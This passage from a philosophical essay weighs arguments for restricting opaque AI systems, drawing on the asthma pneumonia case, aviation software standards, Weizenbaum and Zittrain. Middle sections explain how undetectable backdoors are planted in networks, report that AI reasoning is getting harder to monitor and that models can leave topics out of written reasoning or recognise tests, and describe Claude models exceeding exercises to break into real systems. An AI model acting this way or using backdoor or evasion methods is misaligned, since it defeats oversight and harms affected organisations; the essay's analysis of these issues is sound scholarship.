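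However, Lazar also wants explanations to show that a system makes "the right decision for the right reasons", which is much harder with a large network. As with the clothing in Kroll's credit example, an investigator will probably miss a bad reason that never occurs to her. Lazar says developers should, where possible, build models that let people identify what each feature contributed. He also compares a community that relies on incomprehensible models to a person who lives by horoscopes and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. These parts of his argument favour inspectable systems more than his reassurance about technical explanations suggests.

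A more defensible second premise is that an institution using an opaque system can give reasons for its policy and for choosing the system, but often cannot show that a particular decision followed from the policy. This is enough to support restricting opaque systems where people have a strong claim to have their own case decided by the stated rules.

### Whether accuracy can outweigh the duty

Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better. If accuracy takes priority over explanation in medicine, where lives are at stake, it is not obvious why explanation should take priority in a benefits office.

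Lazar replies that the same reasoning would excuse a wise and benevolent dictator. People have grounds to overthrow such a dictator even if the decisions are good, because they care about equality and self-government. He also thinks medicine is unusual. Randomised trials can measure how well a treatment works, patients generally have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. These conditions often fail when an institution uses a model to govern. If a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. The company that sold the model may also have different interests from the defendant's.

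This reply justifies restricting opaque systems in some settings but not others. Lazar's own conditions would let an agency use an opaque system that performs better if the agency can measure errors properly and its interests align with those of the people it serves. Cancer screening is a plausible case but sentencing is not, so a legislature should treat them differently.

### The case against a general right

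In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider three possible rights: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public power needs publicly acceptable reasons, and a right to a higher-level account of an entire automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what people want.

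Explanations may be superfluous when other remedies are available. A claimant who can have an independent official decide her case again from the beginning may recover her money without ever learning why the first decision went wrong. Likewise, an auditor who finds and corrects a biased model may do more for the people it harmed than thousands of letters of explanation would. Karlan and Kugelberg also object to singling out automated decisions. They see no good reason to demand more justification for an algorithm than for other government policies based on social and natural science.

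They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Vredenburgh's discussion of Kyle Behm suggests why these cases may be hard to count. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same score would not have had a friend to tell them or a lawyer to help. People who never suspect an error do not appeal, so an independent second decision would help them only if the institution reviewed cases automatically.

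Even if Karlan and Kugelberg are right, their conclusion does not rule out the boundary. A legislature can require inspectable sentencing tools because sentencing errors are grave and hard to notice, without believing that everyone has a right to an explanation from every institution. Laws that give individuals such a right are a separate and weaker measure. But Karlan and Kugelberg's argument challenges the first premise. If automatic review and regular audits would correct nearly all the errors in some area, supporters of the boundary need another reason to insist on inspectable systems there. Lazar's point about self-government may be one such reason, though protecting self-government is less urgent than preventing wrongful sentences.

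### The double-standard objection

Zerilli and colleagues raised another objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), which is that human decision-makers are opaque too. Nobody can trace a judge's neural activity from the evidence to the sentence, and her written reasons may rationalise a conclusion she reached because she disliked the defendant. Courts accept those reasons anyway. If they are good enough, the objection goes, a comparable statement of the factors behind a machine's decision should be good enough too, and anyone who insists on following the machine's internal workings is asking for something no human official could provide. If the judge's reasons are not good enough, the boundary would exclude human judges as well as neural networks.

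Lazar rejects such a bleak view of human reasoning, and also says that an institution can explain a decision without exposing anyone's private motives. A court can show what evidence it admitted, what procedure it followed, what rationale it gave and whether it treated similar cases alike. On this view institutions can still owe people explanations, but that doesn't by itself justify restricting opaque systems while keeping inspectable ones, since Lazar thinks institutions that use algorithms could meet the same demands.

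More importantly, people can act on a judge's reasons. A lawyer can challenge them, and an appeal court can overturn a sentence that they do not support, whatever the judge secretly thought. If she says that she reduced a sentence because the defendant was young, lawyers for other young defendants will quote her. People can also blame her and, in serious cases, remove her from office. An official who adopts a network's output can take responsibility for using the network, but she cannot explain why it scored this defendant as it did. A language model can produce an explanation when asked, but not necessarily the true one.

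This reply has limits, because some judges hide their prejudices well and some officials are never questioned. A caseworker who gives no reasons and allows no appeal is no better than an opaque program. The comparison favours people only in institutions that make them give reasons and hold them to those reasons.

A further reply is that a prejudiced loan officer can do a lot of damage, but her victims can usually try another bank, which helps less when banks share a model. Creel and Hellman discuss this problem of scale in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021). Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10 percent of reliable borrowers. If their errors are independent, all three will refuse only one reliable borrower in 1,000. If they use the same model and the same data, all three will refuse 100 in 1,000. Each bank is as accurate as before, but a hundred times as many reliable borrowers are refused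 by all three.

The reply about scale is sound, but it is an argument against uniformity, so it applies equally to inspectable systems. A hand-written formula would also repeat its errors if every bank adopted it. Lazar observes that the chief executive of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. A government worried about repeated errors could require banks to use several different models, and Vredenburgh thinks this variety would make detailed explanations of any one model less important. Inspectability helps mainly by giving readers a better chance of finding an error before it spreads.

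*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg et al., 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An investigator can run the same 10,000 applications through a program twice in an afternoon, once with the names changed, which she couldn't ask a hiring manager to do. She doesn't need to be able to read the program. She can also compare results between groups, as American regulators do when they look for groups hired at less than 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. If an employer accepts 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio is 70 percent, and the employer would be expected to explain the difference.

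Testing a program by changing the entry for race can miss discrimination, because the program may infer race from an address or a school. Lazar adds that race is so bound up with the rest of a person's life that it may be impossible to vary it alone. Comparing acceptance rates avoids that problem, but it shows a pattern in a group and cannot establish whether a particular woman should have got the job. The investigator also needs access to the program and its records, which an employer may refuse.

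Kleinberg and colleagues give a good reason to prefer a program to an unsupervised manager, but not to prefer an opaque program to an inspectable one. An investigator can run all the same tests on an inspectable program, such as a short points score, and can also read it.

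## The argument that unreadable systems cannot be shown to be safe

Being able to read a program as well as test it is only an advantage if readers find faults that testers miss. Supporters of the boundary think they do, and that where a fault could kill someone this is reason enough to do without opaque systems. The argument applies to a car's brakes as much as to a benefits office, because it does not depend on anyone having a right to reasons. It runs as follows:

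1. Tests cover only some of the situations in which people will use a system.
2. A system can behave well in all the tested situations and badly in others.
3. A competent person who reads the system can find such faults before they do harm.
4. Nobody can read an opaque system.
5. Therefore nobody can show that an opaque system is safe outside the situations in which people have tested it.

This argument supports a restriction only if those who want to use a potentially dangerous system must show that it is safe. Regulators already place this burden of proof on the makers of drugs and aircraft, but not on the makers of most software.

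### How much testing can establish

Suppose a bank tests its loan network on 10,000 past applications and finds no bad decisions. If the true rate of bad decisions is *p*, the chance of 10,000 clean results is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, *n* clean tests support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the rate.

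That may be good enough for loans, but aviation regulators expect a failure that would bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, engineers would need three billion hours of faultless testing to show this, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble later use. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) warn in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* that a sepsis-detection model trained on one hospital's records may fail at another with different patients.

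Some systems also behave differently each time they run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set for the model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, a tester who stopped after four would have had a 39 percent chance of missing this behaviour.

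Few people dispute the first two premises. The third and fourth are harder to establish.

### The asthma rule

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from a mid-1990s project to reduce hospital costs in the United States. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. But another method produced readable rules, and one of them was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

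The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. The planned use was dangerous because a hospital that sent asthmatics home on the basis of the rule would have withheld the treatment that kept their death rate low.

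The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial and chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

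Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible interpretable model to records of 14,199 patients from the project. Each fact about a patient contributes a number, which a doctor can read off a graph, and ten pairs of facts each contribute another. The model adds these numbers to a baseline to get a score *s*, and the predicted probability of death is 1/(1 + e^−*s*). A patient with a score of −2.2 has a predicted risk of about 10 percent. If the asthma graph subtracted 0.3 from her score, her predicted risk would fall to 7.6 percent. A doctor can set that graph to zero without changing the other 55 terms.

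The new model had learned the asthma pattern, and it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier or get more of it. They recommended investigating this before removing the terms from the model. The heart-rate graph also revealed that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

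*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that nobody noticed the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s because the old rule-based system had not learned it. The researchers believe the neural network had learned it. If a hospital had used the readable rules as a guide to the network and corrected it only for asthma, the chest-pain pattern would have remained. Reading one model is therefore a poor way to find another's faults, which supports the decision to reject the network rather than repair it.

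The case gives less support to the idea that a reader can find faults from the model alone. The reader also had to know how hospitals treat asthmatics and what the model was for to see that the asthma rule was dangerous. Caruana (2022) later said the unrepaired model was good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under existing care, but needed repair before doctors used it to choose treatment. Caruana and colleagues also caution that even a readable model shows correlations rather than causes.

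A doctor could have found the asthma pattern in the neural network by experiment, but only if she had thought to look for it, as with the clothing in Kroll's credit example. The chest-pain graph showed a pattern nobody had been looking for.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Unlike the researchers in the pneumonia project, a company that trains a model may be dishonest about it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the outcome for any applicant by slightly changing the application. It then sells this service to people who want loans.

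One of their constructions works with any model. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a step that treats a few insignificant digits of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves as the honest classifier would. The bank could test the classifier for years without finding an application on which it differs from the honest one, because finding one would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes that signatures are hard to forge and that the bank can only run the classifier, since someone who could inspect its workings might notice the extra step.

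In the other result, the bank has every weight and all the training data. The result covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, in which training begins by drawing random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but rigs the draw. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the rigged network from one trained honestly. For networks built from *random Fourier features*, which pass the data through randomly chosen waves, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors. That problem is hard if some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For networks of units that replace negative totals with zero, like those in the earlier loan example, the problem is finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

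These results are narrower than the phrase "undetectable backdoors" suggests. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the Fourier construction, an outsider without the key can manipulate the network at least as well as the company can. A later extension to some language models relies on a form of code scrambling that is far too inefficient for practical use.

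Bogdanov and colleagues' construction covers deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Suppose a unit in that layer computes 0.62*a* + 1.37*b* − 0.75*c*. Adding 1 to *a* and subtracting 1 from both *b* and *c* changes the total by 0.62 − 1.37 + 0.75 = 0, so the later layers receive the same number and the output stays the same. Such a combination is easy to find with three inputs, but with thousands of inputs and many units, finding one that nearly cancels everywhere is as hard as solving a lattice problem. A trainer who controls the random draw can arrange to know one, and can then turn any input into a very different one that the network treats as almost identical, for example to get something past a security filter.

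The rigged weights follow nearly the same probability distribution as unrigged ones, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell whether a network was rigged. The proof requires whole-number inputs, a first layer that compresses many inputs into few numbers, and later layers that never greatly magnify or shrink the differences between their inputs.

Backdoors that an attacker plants through training examples are easier to recover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if the secret rule reaches a model only through the labels on its training examples, the training procedure must have learned the rule from them, so a defender with full access and as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. In experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every effective backdoor. But the defender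 needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and may not have any. The result also does not apply to a company that rigs the random draw.

Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs of undetectability depend on mathematical assumptions, as does Bogdanov and colleagues' proof that outsiders cannot find the matching inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues' proof that nobody can detect the rigging does not depend on such assumptions. AI systems have recently overturned some assumptions in cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the schemes. A company that had built its backdoor on a broken signature scheme could switch to one of the newer American standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. CIRG's *Initial Assessment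 of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure. Other findings in the same work strengthened the case for lattices without that structure, on which Continuous Learning With Errors appears to rely.

The theorems make the safety argument's fourth premise much stronger, but only when an untrusted supplier trains the network. The bank's failure to find a backdoor is then no evidence that there isn't one, however good its inspectors are. The theorems don't establish how hard it is to find accidental faults like the asthma rule. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest two possible defences against backdoors. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company used them, or it could add noise to each application before classifying it. They warn that the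 proof takes a lot of computation to produce and that a company which knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it. A public agency that trains its own network does not face this problem unless it distrusts its own staff.

### What safety engineers require of code

Aviation engineers have worked under a version of this argument for decades. Since nobody can test an aircraft for 340,000 years, regulators also look at how developers wrote the software. The main standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and grades software from A to E by how much harm a failure could do. For the higher grades, developers must link each requirement to a part of the design, each part of the design to lines of code, and all of these to tests. The links must also work backwards, so that someone can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves.

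Developers write the tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests exercised. If some lines never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the lines should not be there. At level A, the tests also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. The hypothetical bank's second rule, which combines high repayments with a short time in the job, needs three test cases: one where both conditions hold, one where only the first fails, and one where only the second fails.

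A neural network could pass these checks without anyone learning much about it. The code that multiplies weights by inputs is short, every line serves the requirement to run the network, and a few inputs may be enough to run all of it. But the behaviour that matters comes from the weights, and no requirement corresponds to any particular weight.

Standards bodies have responded with caution rather than a ban. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic control systems, also recommends traceability and advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO and IEC's 2024 technical report, TR 5469, divides AI technologies into three classes: those that engineers can develop under existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known.

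The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance replaces part of the link from requirement to code with *learning assurance*. Developers specify the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the model will perform well on new data. The guidance covers models whose weights are fixed by the time the agency approves them. A large network frozen after training, one of the five test cases, would meet at least that condition.

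Engineers can sometimes prove that a network has a particular safety property without being able to read the network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford checked 300-unit networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network would advise a hard right turn whenever another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. Such a proof covers every input in the specified range, tested or not, so the safety argument's conclusion is false for small networks and precisely stated properties. These proofs become much harder to compute as networks grow. A hospital would also struggle to express "do not send home anyone who needs treatment" as a mathematical property of the patient's recorded facts.

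### How much of a large network anyone can read

Interpretability researchers try to find out what the internal parts of a trained network compute. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which did not match what the tracing showed. But the researchers said that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that tracing even a short prompt took hours of human work.

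People who oversee large models depend heavily on watching what the models do and reading the reasoning they write as they work. This reasoning is easier to follow than the weights, but it may leave out part of the computation, and it is becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

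One cause is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. According to the institute's figures, reported in a Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for earlier models in the tests was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they do this less reliably over very long texts. The institute had no figures on how often models leave topics out in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, but AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood".

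Developers therefore argue for safety in terms of probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment (a general tendency to pursue the wrong aims) that the company does not know about. It cites experience with earlier models, the way the company trained the current ones, and an assessment of their behaviour. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

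Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report in October for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. If the reviewers are right, this reassurance will weaken as the models become more capable, even if nobody finds a new fault.

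Even faults that have already occurred can be hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises. The instructions said the exercises were simulations without internet access, but someone had misconfigured them and the connection was real. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 records, missed one of the four cases. The company later searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious. Such a search can establish what a model has done, but nobody can yet read a model's weights to find out what it would do in a situation the records don't cover.

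The fourth premise is therefore still true of the largest networks, although researchers can now read fragments of them. Legislators would need to review any rule based on this premise as the research progressed.

### Medicines and the value of a track record

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until the pharmacologist John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971. The philosopher Alex John London has used the history of medicine to argue against requiring explanations from medical AI. Doctors have often had reliable treatments without a correct theory of why they work, and plausible theories have led doctors to use harmful treatments. On this view, a hospital should ask whether careful trials show that a system helps patients, and an unreadable system can pass such trials.

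London's point defeats the strongest form of the argument. If "show that it is safe" means producing evidence good enough to act on, people can show that things they do not understand are safe. A hospital would be making a mistake if it rejected an opaque system with excellent trial results in favour of a readable one that nobody had tried on patients.

However, someone has to decide whether a trial is safe enough to start. The pneumonia researchers were planning a clinical trial when they rejected the neural networks. A trial might well have revealed the asthma problem, but only after asthmatic patients sent home on the network's advice had died. Reading a model first is an easy way to avoid some of those deaths. Drug companies similarly test compounds on cells and animals before giving them to people.

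Aspirin also shows how long a rare harm can stay hidden. Doctors did not connect it with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, until around 1980. The remedy was to warn parents, and adults went on taking it. A tablet sold in 1980 contained the same drug as one from 1910, so evidence could accumulate over decades. An AI company may replace its model several times a year, and evidence about one version is weaker evidence about the next. The medicine analogy therefore fits a network that stays fixed much better than one that keeps changing.

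The philosopher Juan Durán and colleagues have a more general account of when a record can justify trust. They argue that people may be justified in believing the results of a computation they cannot follow if a reliable process produces them. Evidence of reliability can come from tests, from the past successes and failures of similar methods, and from experts' knowledge of the field. People already trust weather forecasts on this basis. Few could follow the forecaster's calculations, but they have seen many forecasts come true.

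Durán's account greatly weakens the safety argument where feedback is quick and mistakes are survivable. A forecaster learns by the next day whether it rained. A radiology department can compare a network's readings with later biopsies, though more slowly, and could come to trust an opaque system that way. The argument still holds where errors stay hidden. The hospitals in the pneumonia study, for example, could not have learned from their existing records what would have happened to asthmatic patients without intensive care. It also holds where a single failure would be catastrophic, because a clean record proves very little when the first failure would come too late to serve as a warning.

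### What reading code cannot guarantee

Critics also doubt the third premise, that a reader can find the faults. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that seems to rule out any general method of checking programs. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

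No algorithm can tell, for every loan program, whether it would ever approve anyone. Suppose a regulator had such an algorithm. Take any program P and write a loan program that first runs P and, if P finishes, approves every applicant. The new program approves someone only if P finishes, so the regulator's algorithm would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

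Rice's theorem rules out a single method for checking the behavior of every possible program. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, and programmers can avoid the difficulty by writing programs that are easy to check. For example, developers of safety-critical software often forbid loops that could run indefinitely. The bank's three rules contain no loops, and a clerk can check them in a minute.

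The theorem does not apply to a single pass through a neural network, because the pass always finishes after a fixed number of steps. In principle, someone could check a frozen network by trying every possible input, but there are far too many, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer networks to ordinary programs. It does mean that a rule allowing any hand-written program, however convoluted, would not guarantee that anyone could check what the program does.

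A more practical objection comes from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants wrote short, innocent-looking programs that deliberately did something wrong. The 2015 contest asked for software to help inspectors verify nuclear warheads by comparing a radiation measurement with a reference, but the program had to report a match in some cases where there was none. In Linus Åkesson's winning entry, two files that each looked correct on their own assigned different amounts of memory to the same type of number, so one misread the data it received from the other.

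This shows that a supplier can hide a fault from a competent reader even in a small program, so a buyer who distrusts the supplier should not rely on inspection alone. But anyone who suspects such a trick can confirm it by checking the two definitions, and an automatic tool can look for the same mistake in other programs. The buyer can also hire a second programmer to write the software again from the specification and compare the two versions. By contrast, an inspector of the rigged networks that Bogdanov and colleagues describe could not establish that the trainer had used the trick, even if the inspector suspected that exact trick and had every weight.

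## The argument that a community should understand the tools it depends on

A system can be fair and safe and still leave its users unable to manage without its supplier. Suppose the farmers of a valley share one canal, and for decades they have divided the water by a written rota that sets each farm's weekly hours according to its size. A company then sells them a neural network that controls the gates using weather forecasts and soil sensors. Harvests improve, but after ten years nobody remembers how to draw up a rota.

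One summer the network starts leaving a field dry, and no farmer can find out why. The farmers also want to switch from wheat to rice, but they have to wait for the company to retrain the network. When the company triples its fee, they pay, because without the network they would lose the year's crop. They can no longer repair, adapt or refuse the tool, and the company has gained a good deal of power over the valley, whether or not it meant to.

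The third argument for the boundary is that a self-governing community needs control over the tools it depends on, and loses that control if none of its members understands those tools. Even if the company gave every farmer a satisfactory reason for her share of the water, the people of the valley would have lost some of their ability to run their own affairs.

### Weizenbaum's incomprehensible programs

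Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made this argument about programs written by hand. He first set it out in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) and developed it in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which, as Eurozine notes, has a chapter on "incomprehensible programs".

His examples included the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's computer war games. Teams of programmers built these over many years, adding whatever techniques made them work. By the time the military began to use a system, most of its programmers had left or moved on to other projects, and no person or small team could understand how it worked.

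Rosenberg's master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), which Weizenbaum supervised, quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on how a program can become incomprehensible to its own programmers. Several programmers improve the same program, each testing it on different examples and adding to it independently. The program becomes more effective, but none of them understands all of it. Sometimes a change makes it worse, and they may not be able to explain why.

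Weizenbaum thought this meant that officials would make decisions using rules nobody knew explicitly, and that the rules would become almost impossible to change, because anyone who altered a system without understanding it would probably break it. He pointed out that people already disliked the operating systems of some large computers but couldn't change them much or give them up. Nicholas Carr's *Eliza's world* quotes a similar passage from Weizenbaum's 1976 book, about computers becoming indispensable to any structure that has absorbed them thoroughly enough.

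He also thought that nobody would be responsible for the results, because the Pentagon's systems had no authors in the sense that a written text does. When he was a boy, his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but the boy could at least read the text, imagine its author, and disagree.

This is a problem for proposals to restrict learned systems and leave hand-written ones alone, since such a rule would have exempted every program that worried Weizenbaum. Rosenberg's account of the Bank of America raises another problem, because writing down its rules made the bank less adaptable. When the bank computerised in the late 1960s, the designers discovered that no complete set of rules governed its work, because staff had always handled unusual transactions case by case. The computer needed rules, so the bank had to produce some, and its staff then had less room to make exceptions.

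Weizenbaum distinguished programs that rest on a theory from programs that do not. He approved of Dendral, which applied chemical knowledge, and Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Unless the program had a bug, a user who rejected one of Mathlab's answers was disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory, which she could look up. In a 1979 lecture that Rosenberg quotes, Weizenbaum said that even huge systems could be comprehensible if they were "models of very robust theories".

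A large neural network does badly by this standard. Given enough time, a new team could work through one of the Pentagon's programs and write down its rules, though Weizenbaum, following the mathematician Norbert Wiener, feared they would finish too late for it to matter. Nobody yet knows how to do this for a large network. Benjamin Kuipers, writing at MIT's AI laboratory in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), considered it "exceedingly unlikely" that anyone could solve the hard problems of intelligence without a deep theory. Developers have since solved many of them by training networks whose workings they cannot explain. Weizenbaum's worry therefore applies to far more systems now than when he wrote.

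He did not expect anyone to understand a tool completely. In a passage quoted on his granddaughter Natalie's blog, he observes that actuaries use mathematics whose foundations they almost certainly don't understand, and that people count change without knowing the axioms of arithmetic. How much someone needs to understand depends on what they have to do. Rosenberg's example is an airline reservation system that is clear to the clerks who use it but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. For the canal, it would be enough if some people in the valley understood the controller well enough to mend, change, or replace it.

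Natalie also takes up his remark that people often write programs "in order to come to understand". She argues that people who have a language model write the code miss out on that understanding. If she is right, the long machine-written program among the five test cases may be inspectable and still not meet the valley's needs, because nobody there has worked out what it does. The farmers would need people who had studied the code.

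Weizenbaum had another objection to computers, which applies even when people understand how the programs work. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his view that computers ought not to make judicial or psychiatric judgements even if they sometimes reach correct ones. That would rule out a three-line sentencing program as well as a neural network, so it is not a reason to treat them differently.

### Intellectual debt

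The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's essay *Intellectual Debt* (2022, first published in 2019) describes what happens when people adopt answers that work without knowing why. Drug companies often do this. For example, they sell modafinil, which keeps people awake, with a leaflet stating that its mechanism is unknown. Zittrain calls the missing explanation an *intellectual debt*. People benefit immediately, and the explanation may come later or never. He thinks machine learning is spreading this practice from medicine to almost every field.

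The name "intellectual debt" comes from *technical debt*, programmers' term for the complexity that builds up when they keep making quick fixes. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payment software, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments. One man spent a weekend in jail because he could not pay his bail. A bank can clear technical debt by rewriting its software, at great expense, but clearing an intellectual debt requires someone to discover why the answers are right.

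A single debt of this kind may be worth having, and Zittrain says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it. Such debts become a bigger problem when systems use one another's output. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary used book about flies on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. Two sellers were setting prices by formula. Each day one charged 99.83 percent of the other's price, and the other then charged 127.059 percent of the first's, so the price rose about 27 percent a day. At that rate, a book that started at $50 would pass $1.7 million after 44 days.

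Both formulas were simple and probably hand-written. The trouble came from their combination, so reading either one alone would not have revealed it. But Eisen worked out both formulas from a few days' prices, and then anyone could see the remedy. If two neural networks had been setting the prices, he could still have seen the increases but might never have found out why they happened. Inspectable systems can interact just as badly as opaque ones, but people have a much better chance of working out what went wrong.

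Testing each system separately does not solve this problem, because it misses how the systems interact. Ten systems can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty can form over a million. Zittrain makes a similar point about drugs, whose bad interactions are often discovered only after patients start taking them together. He adds that people who have a theory get a warning when events stop fitting it. The farmers with the written rota knew that it assumed a certain flow in the canal, so if the flow dropped, they knew the rota was wrong before any crops died.

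Zittrain also expects control to shift, as it does from a borrower to a lender. Companies such as Google hold much of the data that produces useful predictions, and may be content with answers that no theory explains. Academics who want to find the theory may never get access to the systems. He proposes tracking where people rely on unexplained answers, and depositing copies of widely used models and data with universities so that researchers can study them. He does not conclude that society should do without these systems, and would worry about relying on them for health predictions but not for pizza recipes.

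### How communities decide

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, which Hoel quotes in The Intrinsic Perspective, the citizens destroy every machine in use for less than 271 years, a cutoff they reach after a series of compromises. The Amish, the best-known real community that limits its technology, consider individual devices more carefully.

The Old Order Amish, whose practices the sociologist Donald Kraybill describes in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), live in church districts of roughly 20 to 40 families. Each district has an *Ordnung*, a set of mostly unwritten rules, which its adult members reaffirm before communion twice a year. Often somebody starts using a new device, and the neighbours and church leaders watch how it affects families, work and visiting, sometimes for years. The district then accepts it, forbids it, or allows it with conditions. Neighbouring districts can reach different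 decisions.

The telephone is a good example, as the historian Diane Zimmerman Umble describes in *Holding the Line* (1996). Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early 1900s. The church decided against them around 1910, amid a dispute that contributed to a split in the congregation. People feared that calls would replace visits and bring the outside world into the house. Later the districts came to accept shared telephones in small sheds away from the house, so that a farmer could call a vet without phone conversations intruding on family meals.

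Other rules follow the same pattern. Many districts forbid electricity from the public grid but let workshops run saws and drills on compressed air from a diesel engine. Many allow a tractor engine to power machinery at the barn but keep horses for the fields, partly because tractors would let each family farm more land with less help. Some let businesses use computers for letters and accounts if the computers have no internet connection.

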